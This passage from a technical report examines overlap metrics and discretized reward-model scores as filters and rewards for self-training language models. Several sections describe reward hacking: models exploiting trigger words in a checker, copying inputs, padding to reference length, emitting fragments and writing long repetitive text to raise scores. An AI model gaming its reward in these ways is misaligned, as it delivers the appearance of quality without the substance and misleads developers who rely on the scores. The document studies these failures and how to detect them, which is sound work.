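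The evidence on removing the division is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with 0/1 rewards. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a 2-billion-parameter model did better with the division, whether or not the reward was graded.

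A developer can also use a few score bands instead of one threshold. If every score from 0.2 up to 0.4 earns the same reward, and every score from 0.4 up to 0.6 earns the next higher one, the first three samples in the table tie and the fourth gets a different reward. Unlike a single threshold, the bands distinguish a score of 0.5 from one of 0.9.

### Rounding off the scores of reward models

The most careful tests of coarser rewards used reward models rather than overlap metrics. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) showed that reward models often give different scores to equally good answers. For example, a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019 has several correct answers. One popular reward model gave the correct answers scores from −1.3 down to −19.3, and it gave a wrong answer −18.8, higher than at least one correct answer.

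On prompts with several right answers, they measured how often a good answer scored clearly above a bad one and how often two equally good or equally bad answers roughly tied. They then compared the raw scores with a cut at the median and with a method that groups scores the reward model can't reliably tell apart. The method finds those groups by running the reward model four times with small random changes and measuring how much each score varies.

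| Scores from the reward model Skywork V1 | Good clearly above bad | Equal answers tied |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Cut at the median | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| Grouped | 97.4% | 52.5% |

The crude cut at the median produced the most ties but lost almost a third of the useful distinctions, while grouping kept nearly all of them. The cut presumably lost so many because the median can fall far from the gap between good and bad answers.

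Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on raw and grouped scores. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they count it as significantly worse in none. In one comparison, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with grouping because a run failed, but results varied so widely between runs that they didn't count the drop as significant.

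In another experiment, they trained a reward model partly on a preference for hedging words such as "possibly". With the raw scores, the model learned to hedge so much that its answers got worse. Grouping the scores reduced this effect. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports a similar result for empathetic dialogue, where discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones and the model began to exploit the reward later. For factual accuracy, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compared a pass/fail reward with a 0-to-10 rating from the same checking model. It attributes its results to judging each response as a whole and using a binary reward.

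These findings may not carry over to BLEU or ROUGE. The theory in *Discretizing Reward Models* assumes that noise in the score is less than half the gap between one level of quality and the next, so a well-placed threshold removes the noise without any loss. Overlap scores often violate this assumption. A good paraphrase can score below a bad answer that shares more wording with the reference, and neither a threshold nor a set of bands can correct that order.

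With short answers, the choice of reward may hardly matter. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, once with exact match as the reward and once with graded token F1. Over five question-answering tests, the model averaged 48.0 with exact match and 48.2 with F1. With F1 it scored 1.2 and 1.8 points higher on two tests that require several steps of reasoning, so it must have scored about 2 points lower in total on the other three.

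### Thresholds in DSPy

DSPy, an open-source library for building and tuning programs that call language models, implements several of these rules. Its basic optimiser, BootstrapFewShot, runs a "teacher" on each training example, scores the output, and adds passing outputs to the prompt as worked examples. By default the teacher is a copy of the program itself, so this is the self-training loop, except that it adds examples to the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model.

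`metric_threshold` is the minimum score an output must reach. If the developer leaves it out, the software converts the score to true or false, according to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*. DSPy uses Python, where every number except zero counts as true. A developer who plugs in ROUGE-L and forgets the threshold would accept any output that shares a single word with the reference.

Another setting, `max_rounds`, allows further attempts at an example until one passes. The documentation advises against more than two or three rounds unless the metric is strict, because each round adds cost. Retries also add false accepts. In the earlier calibration example, about 5.7% of bad samples passed a threshold of 0.5. If the model can't answer a prompt at all, three attempts would raise the chance of accepting a bad answer to 16%.

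DSPy also has an optimiser that fine-tunes a model on the outputs it collects, which is closer to self-training. It takes a metric but has no `metric_threshold` setting. The safest approach is to put the threshold comparison inside the metric, so that it returns true or false.

The built-in metric `answer_exact_match` has a misleading name. It tests for exact match by default, but if its setting `frac` is below 1, it accepts any answer whose token F1 against at least one reference is at least `frac`. It first lowercases both texts and drops punctuation and articles. With `frac` at 0.3, it would accept the earlier sample about the meeting on Friday, which has an F1 of 0.4.

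SemanticF1 uses a language model's judgement instead of word counts. The model estimates how much of the answer the reference supports (precision) and how much of the reference the answer covers (recall), and the software combines the two into an F1 score. The metric returns that score during evaluation, but during optimisation it returns only whether the score is at least 0.66, which counts as a pass. An answer that is entirely correct but covers only half of the reference scores 0.667 and just passes.

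DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* explains that evaluation calls for a continuous score, while optimisation needs "a clean pass/fail signal the search can chase". A pass/fail signal makes sense when the optimiser has to decide whether to keep an example, but there is less reason to use one with GRPO, which can use the score directly. The documentation also warns that a metric whose results vary between runs will select whichever outputs happened to pass. This can apply to SemanticF1, since its judge is a language model.

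### Two studies that disagree about BLEU

Chang et al. and Jiang et al. both trained models with GRPO, using BLEU as a graded reward, but came to opposite conclusions. Neither tested a BLEU threshold.

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts and selected the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained three models on these prompts and averaged the results over the same four instruction-following tests they had used to compare references.

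| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 25.8 | 35.3 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 33.8 | 44.6 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 36.2 | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on references, one pass | 32.2 | 40.0 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on references, equal steps | 37.7 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with BLEU as the reward scored within 1.3 points of training with the reward model and 4.6 points above one pass of fine-tuning on the references. Random rewards had almost no effect on that model and harmed the smaller one, so the gain did not come from running GRPO alone.

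The last row weakens the case for BLEU. GRPO took 1,250 training steps, while one pass of fine-tuning takes far fewer. When Chang and colleagues gave fine-tuning 1,250 steps, it scored 1.2 points higher than BLEU on the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.9 points higher on the smaller one. They note that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. But equal steps still favour GRPO in one respect, because GRPO also generates and scores samples at every step.

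The Llama results are hard to interpret. That model had already been fine-tuned on all 50,000 references, because it could not otherwise handle chat prompts well enough for GRPO. Its scores after further training differ by less than two points.

Jiang and colleagues used BLEU as a baseline for their own reward, which is based on key phrases and stylistic features of the reference. They randomly sampled 10,000 prompts and had GPT-4o-mini write the references. They report averages over five tests, and each result is the mean of three runs.

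| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |

The BLEU reward did much better than a random reward, but it scored 3 to 5 points below fine-tuning on the same references and 5 to 6 points below the reward model. On the Llama model, which had already completed its full instruction training, the BLEU reward gave slightly worse results than no further training.

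The two studies disagree less about fine-tuning than it seems from their headlines. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes at a learning rate of 2e-5, while Chang and colleagues used one pass at 5e-6 in their main experiments. With a reasonable amount of training, fine-tuning beats BLEU on both Qwen models in both studies. The studies disagree mainly about the reward model, which was barely better than BLEU in one and clearly better in the other.

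### Why the results differ

The choice of prompts probably explains part of the result. Chang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000-prompt sets of different difficulty, again measured by the untrained model's BLEU scores.

| Prompts for BLEU training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.3 |
| Easy | 33.4 |
| Medium | 38.8 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Hard | 45.3 |

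Using random prompts instead of hard ones lowered the score by 4.6 points, about the same as the gap between BLEU and fine-tuning in the second study. The tests are different, though, and nobody ran fine-tuning on each of these prompt sets, so fine-tuning might have dropped as much with random prompts.

The table shows that training on easy prompts, where the model's answer already has a high BLEU score, brought no improvement. A fixed BLEU threshold accepts most of its samples from these prompts. This evidence is indirect because the experiment used graded rewards, but it is another reason to cap the number of samples per prompt or use relative thresholds.

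The references differed too. Chang and colleagues used references of at most 512 tokens. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write extra references for their own method, and these averaged 652 tokens. If their BLEU references were as long, they were close in length to the Gemini references that had worked so badly. However, Jiang and colleagues let the model write up to 1,024 tokens, twice as much.

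The averages aren't comparable because Jiang and colleagues included two tests of whether answers obey explicit constraints, such as a required format, and scored one test out of 10 and the others out of 100. But both studies used the Arena-Hard test with the same judge and the same opposing model. The 7-billion-parameter model with BLEU scored 29.3 on that test in the first study and 44.1 in the second.

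Something besides better references must help explain that difference, because the score from training with a reward model, which uses no references, rose even more, from 29.8 to 53.5. The prompts, the longer answers or the newer reward model in the second study may have contributed, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each one matters.

An outside comparison also favours reward models. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tested the models that Chang and colleagues released, and found that the Llama version scored about 13 points lower than the paper's own model on chat and creative writing. The paper's model was trained with a reward model and also learned to reason before answering, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone. When Chang and colleagues made a model reason before answering in BLEU training, its average score fell from 45.3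 to 38.6.

### When to train on the references instead

A developer who has references to score against can also fine-tune on them directly. In both studies, given enough training, this fine-tuning worked at least as well as a BLEU reward on the Qwen models. Self-generated data is therefore worth using only if it adds something the references lack.

In maths, where the reference gives only the final answer, generated samples add the worked solutions. They don't have this role when the reference is already a complete summary or explanation.

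Samples can still help if the selection adds information. Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a reward they designed, had it answer the 10,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. The copy scored 29.2, compared with 26.7 for a model fine-tuned on the references. When the answers came from the model fine-tuned on the references, the score was only 25.0, so the benefit did not come simply from training on text in a model's own style. Their reward used three references per prompt and another model's choice of key phrases, which is more information than a ROUGE-L threshold would add.

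Some evidence favours a graded reward over fine-tuning on the references. *RLSR* (2025) used the similarity between embeddings of the sample and the reference as the reward. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this beat fine-tuning in 12 of 18 tests with one dataset and 16 of 18 with another. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it won 14 of 18 with each dataset. These counts don't measure the size of the gains, but the results suggest that a measure less tied to exact wording can make better use of the same references.

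Training on the model's own samples may also damage its other abilities less than fine-tuning on references does. In the second study, fine-tuning on 100,000 references lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.8 to 60.4, while GRPO with BLEU left it at 67.2. Fine-tuning on 10,000 references lowered the score only to 66.1, so the advantage matters mainly when the reference data is plentiful and in an unfamiliar style.

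*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) used BLEU as a graded reward for models that take speech as input. One variant also added the reference to each group of samples, which improved speech translation but made spoken question answering worse. The paper suggests the results differed because the starting model had already learned to translate but not to answer questions, so learning from text it had not written was unstable for question answering.

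It makes sense to fine-tune a model on the references first and use its score as the baseline. The developer can then train another copy of the model on the filtered samples for the same number of steps, and a third on both. If neither scores higher than the baseline, the filter isn't worth using, even if its threshold separates good samples from bad ones well.

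## How rewarding word overlap goes wrong

Suppose the reference summary of a medical study is "the trial found that the drug reduced deaths". One sample reads "the trial found that the drug increased deaths". It shares seven of its eight words with the reference, in the same order, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.875. Another sample reads "fewer patients died when given the medicine in the study". It is true, but the only word it shares with the reference is "the", which appears twice in both, so it scores 0.22. An acceptance rule with a threshold of 0.5 adds the false sentence to the training data and discards the true one.

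Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any value low enough to accept the true sentence also accepts the false one. Unsmoothed BLEU also ranks the false sentence higher, at 0.71 compared with 0 for the true one. A graded reward would fail too, since GRPO favours whichever sample scores higher.

### What a wrong word costs

Overlap metrics give "increased" no more weight than "the". If a sample matches an $n$-word reference except for one substituted word that appears nowhere else in the reference, its ROUGE-L F1 is $1 - 1/n$. The penalty shrinks as texts get longer, so in a 100-word summary the same reversal would cost only 0.01. Errors in numbers, negations and names are just as cheap:

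| Reference | False sample | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| the drug did not reduce deaths | the drug did reduce deaths | 0.91 |
| the company cut 300 jobs in march | the company cut 3000 jobs in march | 0.86 |
| smith sued jones over the patent | jones sued smith over the patent | 0.67 |

The first two samples would pass even a threshold of 0.7. The third has a perfect token F1 because token F1 ignores word order. A good paraphrase changes most of the words, so it scores far lower than any of these incorrect samples.

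Adding references solves only half of the problem. In the drug example, a second reference about fewer patients dying would get the true sentence accepted. But if the rule takes the best score over all references, the false sentence still scores 0.875, because an extra reference can never lower the best score.

Such errors matter less when researchers compare whole systems, because many cancel out in the average. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, noted that ROUGE agrees well with human judgement at that level. But when they checked it against human ratings of 2,500 individual summaries of 500 news articles, its scores hardly helped to identify the summaries people liked.

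### Trivial answers to long questions

When answers are long, a text can score well without answering the question. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) studied questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where each question has about 12 human answers. The benchmark scores an answer by its highest ROUGE-L against any of them, on a scale of 0 to 100. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer built a system that topped the public leaderboard, then compared it with two deliberately useless methods, one that copied the question five times and one that gave a random answer from the training set.

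| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier question-answering system | 16.1 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

The copied question scored higher than both earlier systems and came within about a point of a real human answer. A threshold that accepted a typical human answer would therefore also accept many copied questions.

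The new system scored higher than the human answers, but volunteers who saw one answer of each kind preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On factual correctness, they preferred the human answer 76% of the time and the system's 2% of the time, based on 86 ratings.

The human score is probably a little too low, because people who answer on Reddit can read the existing answers and may avoid repeating them, which reduces the overlap between human answers. That doesn't explain why the copied question scored so high.

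Krishna and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to score shortened versions of their system's answers. The full answers averaged 187 tokens and scored 24.4. Removing the second half lowered the score by only one point, to 23.4, and the first tenth alone, about 18 tokens, still scored 17.4. In these experiments they only evaluated answers and did not train a model on the scores.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

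A flawed acceptance rule can still improve a model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward that is sometimes wrong, and summarises the errors in one number:

$$J = (\text{share of good samples that pass}) - (\text{share of bad samples that pass}).$$

If $J$ is positive, errors mainly slow learning. If $J$ is negative, bad samples pass more often than good ones, and training makes the model worse.

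In the earlier calibration example, $J$ is 0.36 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.34 at 0.5 and 0.08 at 0.7. By this measure the two lower thresholds are about equally good, although their precision differs greatly. Other evidence favours the stricter one, 0.5. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on code generation in which false accepts did more harm than false rejects at the same $J$. At $J = 0.3$, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors.

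Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

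An overlap metric's errors depend on the sample's wording, so they aren't random. In the drug example, the false sample passes because it follows the reference's phrasing. $J$ may be positive across a dataset but negative on prompts where the good samples are paraphrases and the bad ones are near-copies with an error. GRPO compares samples within each prompt, so on those prompts it would train the model in the wrong direction.

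When a checker's errors depend on the text of a response, a model can also learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test on arithmetic problems in which the checker accepted any response containing a trigger word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was a response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the expected reward and how often the model produced it before training.

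Nobody ran this test with BLEU or ROUGE, but it suggests that a model could exploit them too. Without discovering an unusual word, a model can reuse the prompt, write to a favourable length or rely on phrases that occur in many references. Models already do all three to some extent.

### Copying the input

Rewarding word overlap encourages copying most when the input and the reference are naturally similar, as in paraphrasing, grammar correction and some kinds of summarisation. Hao, Liu and Mou (2022) give figures for paraphrasing in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*. They trained T5-Base, a small language model, on 124,000 pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning, then used several methods to train it further on 510,000 questions without paraphrases.

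| Output | BLEU against the reference | BLEU against the input |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 29.9 | 100 |
| T5-Base, trained on pairs | 30.8 | 44.8 |
| After self-training with no filter | 31.4 | 48.0 |
| After training with a BLEU-based reward | 30.8 | 44.2 |
| Human paraphrase | – | 29.9 |

The trained model scored less than one BLEU point above an unchanged copy of the input, and all three earlier paraphrasing systems in the comparison scored below the copy. A BLEU threshold would therefore not reliably separate useful paraphrases from copies.

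Self-training made the model copy more, raising the overlap with the input from 44.8 to 48.0. Hao and colleagues explain that the model's own outputs were already closer to the input than human paraphrases were, so training on them reinforced the copying. A BLEU filter would do little to stop this, because copies score well.

The BLEU-based reward, however, did not increase copying. BLEU needs a reference paraphrase, so for questions without one, the reward came from a model trained to predict the BLEU score. The experiment shows that a model can score well on BLEU by copying, but it does not show that optimising BLEU leads a model to copy.

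### Padding to the right length

Length gives a model another way to raise its score. For BLEU, a short calculation shows how far padding pays. Let the sample have $c$ words and the reference $r$, with $c \le r$. Ignoring small effects at the ends of the text, each n-gram precision is the number of matches divided by $c$, so

$$\mathrm{BLEU} \approx e^{1 - r/c} \cdot \frac{M}{c},$$

where $M$ is the geometric mean of the four match counts. Suppose the model now adds words that match nothing. $M$ stays the same, the precision falls and the brevity penalty becomes milder. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $c$ is $r/c^2 - 1/c$, which is positive as long as $c < r$. Meaningless padding therefore raises BLEU until the sample is exactly as long as the reference.

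Adding 50 words of nonsense to a 50-word sample with a 100-word reference multiplies its BLEU score by $e/2$, a 36% increase, so a sample just below the threshold would pass.

ROUGE-L has no brevity penalty, and padding pays only if some of it matches. Adding $k$ words, of which $m$ extend the common subsequence, raises F1 when

$$\frac{m}{k} > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

At an F1 of 0.2, which is common for open-ended answers, padding raises the score if more than one in ten of its words match. Words such as "the" and "of" can easily reach that rate. At an F1 of 0.8, more than four in ten must match, so padding helps weak samples most.

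Padding an answer by repeating its own text raises its ROUGE-L score only slightly. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the first tenth of each answer until it reached full length, the score rose from 17.4 to 18.2. New text on the same topic would match more of the reference answer.

### Stock phrases and loss of variety

The same inequality explains why stock phrases can increase the reward. A phrase such as "it is important to note that" has no connection to the prompt, but it occurs in enough formal answers that including it may increase the reward on average. A model can add it to every answer without understanding the question.

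Li and colleagues found that a model trained with ROUGE-L as a graded reward wrote generic answers. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, it gave a textbook definition of each but didn't sort them. The share of repeated word pairs in its answers rose from 4.7% to 8.6% after training, compared with 4.6% after training with a BERTScore reward.

The metric may not be the only cause of the repetition. Fine-tuning directly on the same references raised repetition to 8.3%, so the model may have learned to repeat itself by imitating poor references. Li and colleagues also suggest that the reward signal was too weak for the model to learn much from it, since the reward barely rose during training.

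Models trained with BLEU can also pick up habits that are rare in the references. After this training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in Chang and colleagues' experiments began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the larger one began 27.1% that way. Fewer than 1% of the references used that word, so it can't have earned much reward. Models trained with a reward model began to use "Sure!" in a similar way. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified slight tendencies that the models already had. One extra word in an answer of several hundred barely lowers the BLEU score, so the reward did little to discourage it.

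Loss of variety can occur even if every accepted sample is good. Suppose a model writes half its answers in a style close to the references and half in an equally good but different style. The first style passes the threshold 60% of the time, the second 20%. After one round, three quarters of the accepted samples are in the first style. If fine-tuning changes how often the model uses each style but not the pass rate within it, the ratio triples every round:

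| After round | Share in the references' style |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 99% |

Meanwhile, the yield rises from 40% towards 60%, which looks like progress although the answers are no better. A cap on samples per prompt would not stop the drift, because the cap doesn't affect which style passes.

This is only an arithmetic argument, and direct measurements of variety over several rounds of overlap filtering are hard to find. Hao and colleagues' work on unfiltered self-training is related evidence, but they did only a single pass and measured copying, not how varied the outputs were.

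### ROUGE as a reward for summaries

Researchers tried overlap metrics as rewards well before GRPO. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, 2017) trained models on 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with summaries of about 53 words. The reward was graded. The model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always choosing the most likely next word, and training favoured the sampled summary if its ROUGE-L score was higher.

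They compared this with ordinary training on the references and with a mixture of the two methods. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing where it came from.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the references | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had by far the best ROUGE-L score but by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One summary of a report on a Formula One race ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." A lone "In" or "And" is useless to a reader, but it has a fair chance of matching a word in the reference. The Formula One summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, higher than the other two models' summaries of the same article.

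The summary from the model trained with the ROUGE reward also suggested that Jenson Button had finished ahead of Nico Rosberg, although Button never started the race. The names and the wording came from the article, but there it was Lewis Hamilton who had finished ahead of Rosberg. The model trained only on references also invented a fact about Button, so the ROUGE reward was not the only cause of this kind of error.

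Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, as a reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The combined method is more promising. Readers slightly preferred its summaries to those of the model trained only on references, and its ROUGE-L score was also higher. Training on human-written text apparently kept the language fluent while the reward improved the content. This is a reason to keep some human-written answers in the data during self-training.

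*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with reward models trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. A 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and the researchers picked the one with the highest score. They repeated this best-of-$N$ selection with larger and larger $N$ and had people compare the selected summaries with the reference summaries.

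The share of highest-scoring summaries that people preferred stopped rising sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. Beyond that point, selecting for higher ROUGE scores gave worse summaries. No training took place, so the decline came from selection alone. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a very strict filter, although it kept the highest-scoring sample instead of applying a threshold.

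ROUGE also became less useful as the models improved. For pairs of summaries from models trained only on references, it matched the labellers' choices about 57% of the time. For pairs from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The reward models still matched the labellers' choices 62% of the time. This is another reason to recheck the threshold after each round of self-training.

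The reward models were better at detecting small changes in content. When a reference summary was compared with a copy that swapped the people's roles, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 97.2% of the time. But reward models could also be exploited. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model hard against an early reward model, the reward model's predictions eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

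Replacing word overlap with a learned score does not by itself remove this problem. Li and colleagues used a reward model that favoured long answers, and the model they trained with it went from an average of 194 words per answer to 710. GPT-4's rating of the model rose from 3.59 to 3.99, while the rating from human raters, who were among the paper's authors, fell from 3.21 to 2.55.

### Why a single round of filtering is safer

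A filter can only select from what the model already writes. If a share $q$ of the samples for a prompt passes, and fine-tuning reproduces the accepted samples in the same proportions, then each accepted output becomes $1/q$ times as likely:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{q} \quad \text{if } y \text{ passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the earlier calibration example, a threshold of 0.5 gave a yield of 16%. At that yield, one round can make an output at most 6.25 times as likely, so a trick that appeared in one of 10,000 samples would appear in at most one of 1,600. Several rounds can multiply the effect, especially if the threshold rises or the model generalises the trick to new prompts. Online reinforcement learning draws new samples from the changing model at every step, so it can build on each small success hundreds of times.

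The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, quantifies the difference. It is $\log(1/q)$ for the filter above and $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for best-of-$N$ selection. Stiennon and colleagues also measured it for models they trained with PPO against a reward model rather than ROUGE.

| Method | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|
| One filtering round, 50% yield | 0.7 |
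| Best of 8 | 1.2 |
| One filtering round, 16% yield | 1.8 |
| One filtering round, 3% yield | 3.5 |
| Best of 2,048 | 6.6 |
| PPO, final 6.7-billion-parameter model | 14.0 |
| PPO, final 1.3-billion-parameter model | 18.0 |

Moving further from the starting model doesn't by itself make a model worse. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-$N$ and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further. How hard the method pushes up the score matters more. One round at a moderate yield pushes gently, but the ROUGE experiment with 2,048 summaries suggests that a single round can still do damage if it keeps only the highest-scoring outputs.

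Fine-tuning can also change the model more than the formula allows. If few samples pass and the developer trains on them many times, the model may memorise them along with their most obvious shared features. With a filter, though, the developer can check for copies and padding before training.

### How far BLEUBERI answers the worry

*BLEUBERI* is the main evidence that rewarding word overlap does not always severely degrade a model's output. Chang and colleagues used BLEU as a graded reward in online reinforcement learning, which should put more pressure on a model than a filter does. Their 7-billion-parameter model did not start producing fragments. They also checked for hidden damage in three ways.

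The first was factual accuracy, measured with VeriScore, a program that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks each one against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that the results support with whether the answer contains enough of them.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | LongFact | AskHistorians | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on references | 81.6 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
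| GRPO, reward model | 87.0 | 50.5 | 60.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 89.0 | 54.2 | 60.5 |

BLEU did best on two of the three datasets and practically tied on the third. The share of supported claims was highest with BLEU on all three. This is surprising, since a wrong fact lowers a BLEU score so little. The likely explanation is that correct answers to the same question tend to share names, dates and terms, while wrong answers differ from the reference in many ways. If so, BLEU may reward accuracy on average even though it misses a single reversed word.

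The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it doesn't show that training with BLEU improved the model's accuracy. It also used only 100 questions each from LongFact and AskHistorians and 200 from FreshQA. VeriScore makes mistakes, too. In one published example, it marked the claim that a woman had lived through the Great Depression as supported in one place and unsupported in another. It also checks only whether claims are true, not whether they answer the question.

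The second test was creative writing, where matching a reference might seem most harmful. Another language model judged the answers to the creative tasks in WildBench, a set of real user requests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 47.2 | 61.9 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 60.4 | 54.1 | 66.8 |
| GRPO, reward model | 67.2 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 66.7 | 58.4 | 66.4 |

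The BLEU reward improved all three models and came within half a point of the reward model on the largest Qwen model. But this test measures the quality of each answer separately. A model that wrote every story in the same pleasant style could still do well, so the result doesn't show whether the models lost variety.

The third was a blind comparison in which two annotators saw 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter model and one from the model trained with a reward model. Chang and colleagues had removed the tell-tale openers. One annotator judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. Both were co-authors of the paper, though they had not helped to set up the comparison or seen the outputs before.

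"At least as good" includes ties, so these figures favour the BLEU model. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5% of cases. If more than 5% of that annotator's verdicts were ties, the BLEU model lost more often than it won. Agreement between the two annotators was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The test makes a large loss of quality unlikely, but it can't establish that the two models are equal.

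The training conditions also favoured BLEU, because the references were good and of moderate length, and training made a single pass over the prompts. Results were much worse with Gemini's long references and with the poorer references that Li and colleagues used for ROUGE-L.

A single pass can be long enough for a model to find a loophole. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a language model as the judge in which half of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers within about 170 steps. Chang and colleagues trained for 1,250 steps without a comparable failure. BLEU prevents that particular failure because an empty answer scores zero. Copying and padding score higher than empty answers, but they require a model to move away from the fluent answers it already writes, which also earn reward when the reference is good. Longer training, or several rounds with the same references, would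 give the model more opportunity to find a loophole, but Chang and colleagues did not study the effect of training time.

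## Checking the accepted data and replacing word overlap

A threshold that worked on the calibration sample can stop working once training has changed the model. A developer therefore has to check the accepted data in every round, and needs a replacement for word overlap if the checks fail. Most experiments with the alternatives used graded rewards, but one, on personalised writing, filtered samples with a threshold.

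### Checks for each round

Reading the data is the most informative check. After each round, a person should read about 50 random accepted samples and 50 random rejected ones. The accepted samples show what the next model will imitate, including any copied prompts, sentence fragments or wrong facts. If many of the rejected samples are good paraphrases, the rule is selecting for wording more than for quality. A sample this small reveals only common faults, because even if all 50 accepted samples are good, up to 6% of the accepted data could still be bad, at 95% confidence.

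A program can track four other signs across the whole dataset:

| Statistic | How to compute it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Share of samples accepted, for each type of prompt | It rises but the samples read no better, or it falls to almost nothing for one type |
| Length | Average words in accepted samples, all samples and references | Samples drift towards the generation limit or pad up to the reference |
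| Copying | BLEU of each sample against its input | It rises each round or exceeds the figure for human answers |
| Variety | BLEU of each sample against the others for its prompt (Self-BLEU), and the share of distinct word pairs | Self-BLEU rises, the share of distinct pairs falls, or a few openings become very common |

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) shows how clearly a response's length or variety can reveal a problem. In one experiment, a model was rewarded for responses to which the starting model assigned high probability. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which corresponds to a typical token probability rising from 0.22 to 0.51, but the rating for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct token pairs dropped from 0.713 to 0.177.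 The model had learned to write long, repetitive text because repetition is easy to predict.

The last check is to score the model's outputs on prompts kept out of training, using a quality measure that isn't used to accept samples. If the acceptance score rises while this independent score stays flat or falls, the model is exploiting the acceptance rule, and the developer should go back to the last good model and change the rule. With a filter, this takes fairly little compute, because a program can rescore the stored samples without generating new ones. If the independent score rises but the acceptance score doesn't, the model may be improving in ways that word overlap can't detect, and the threshold needs recalibrating.

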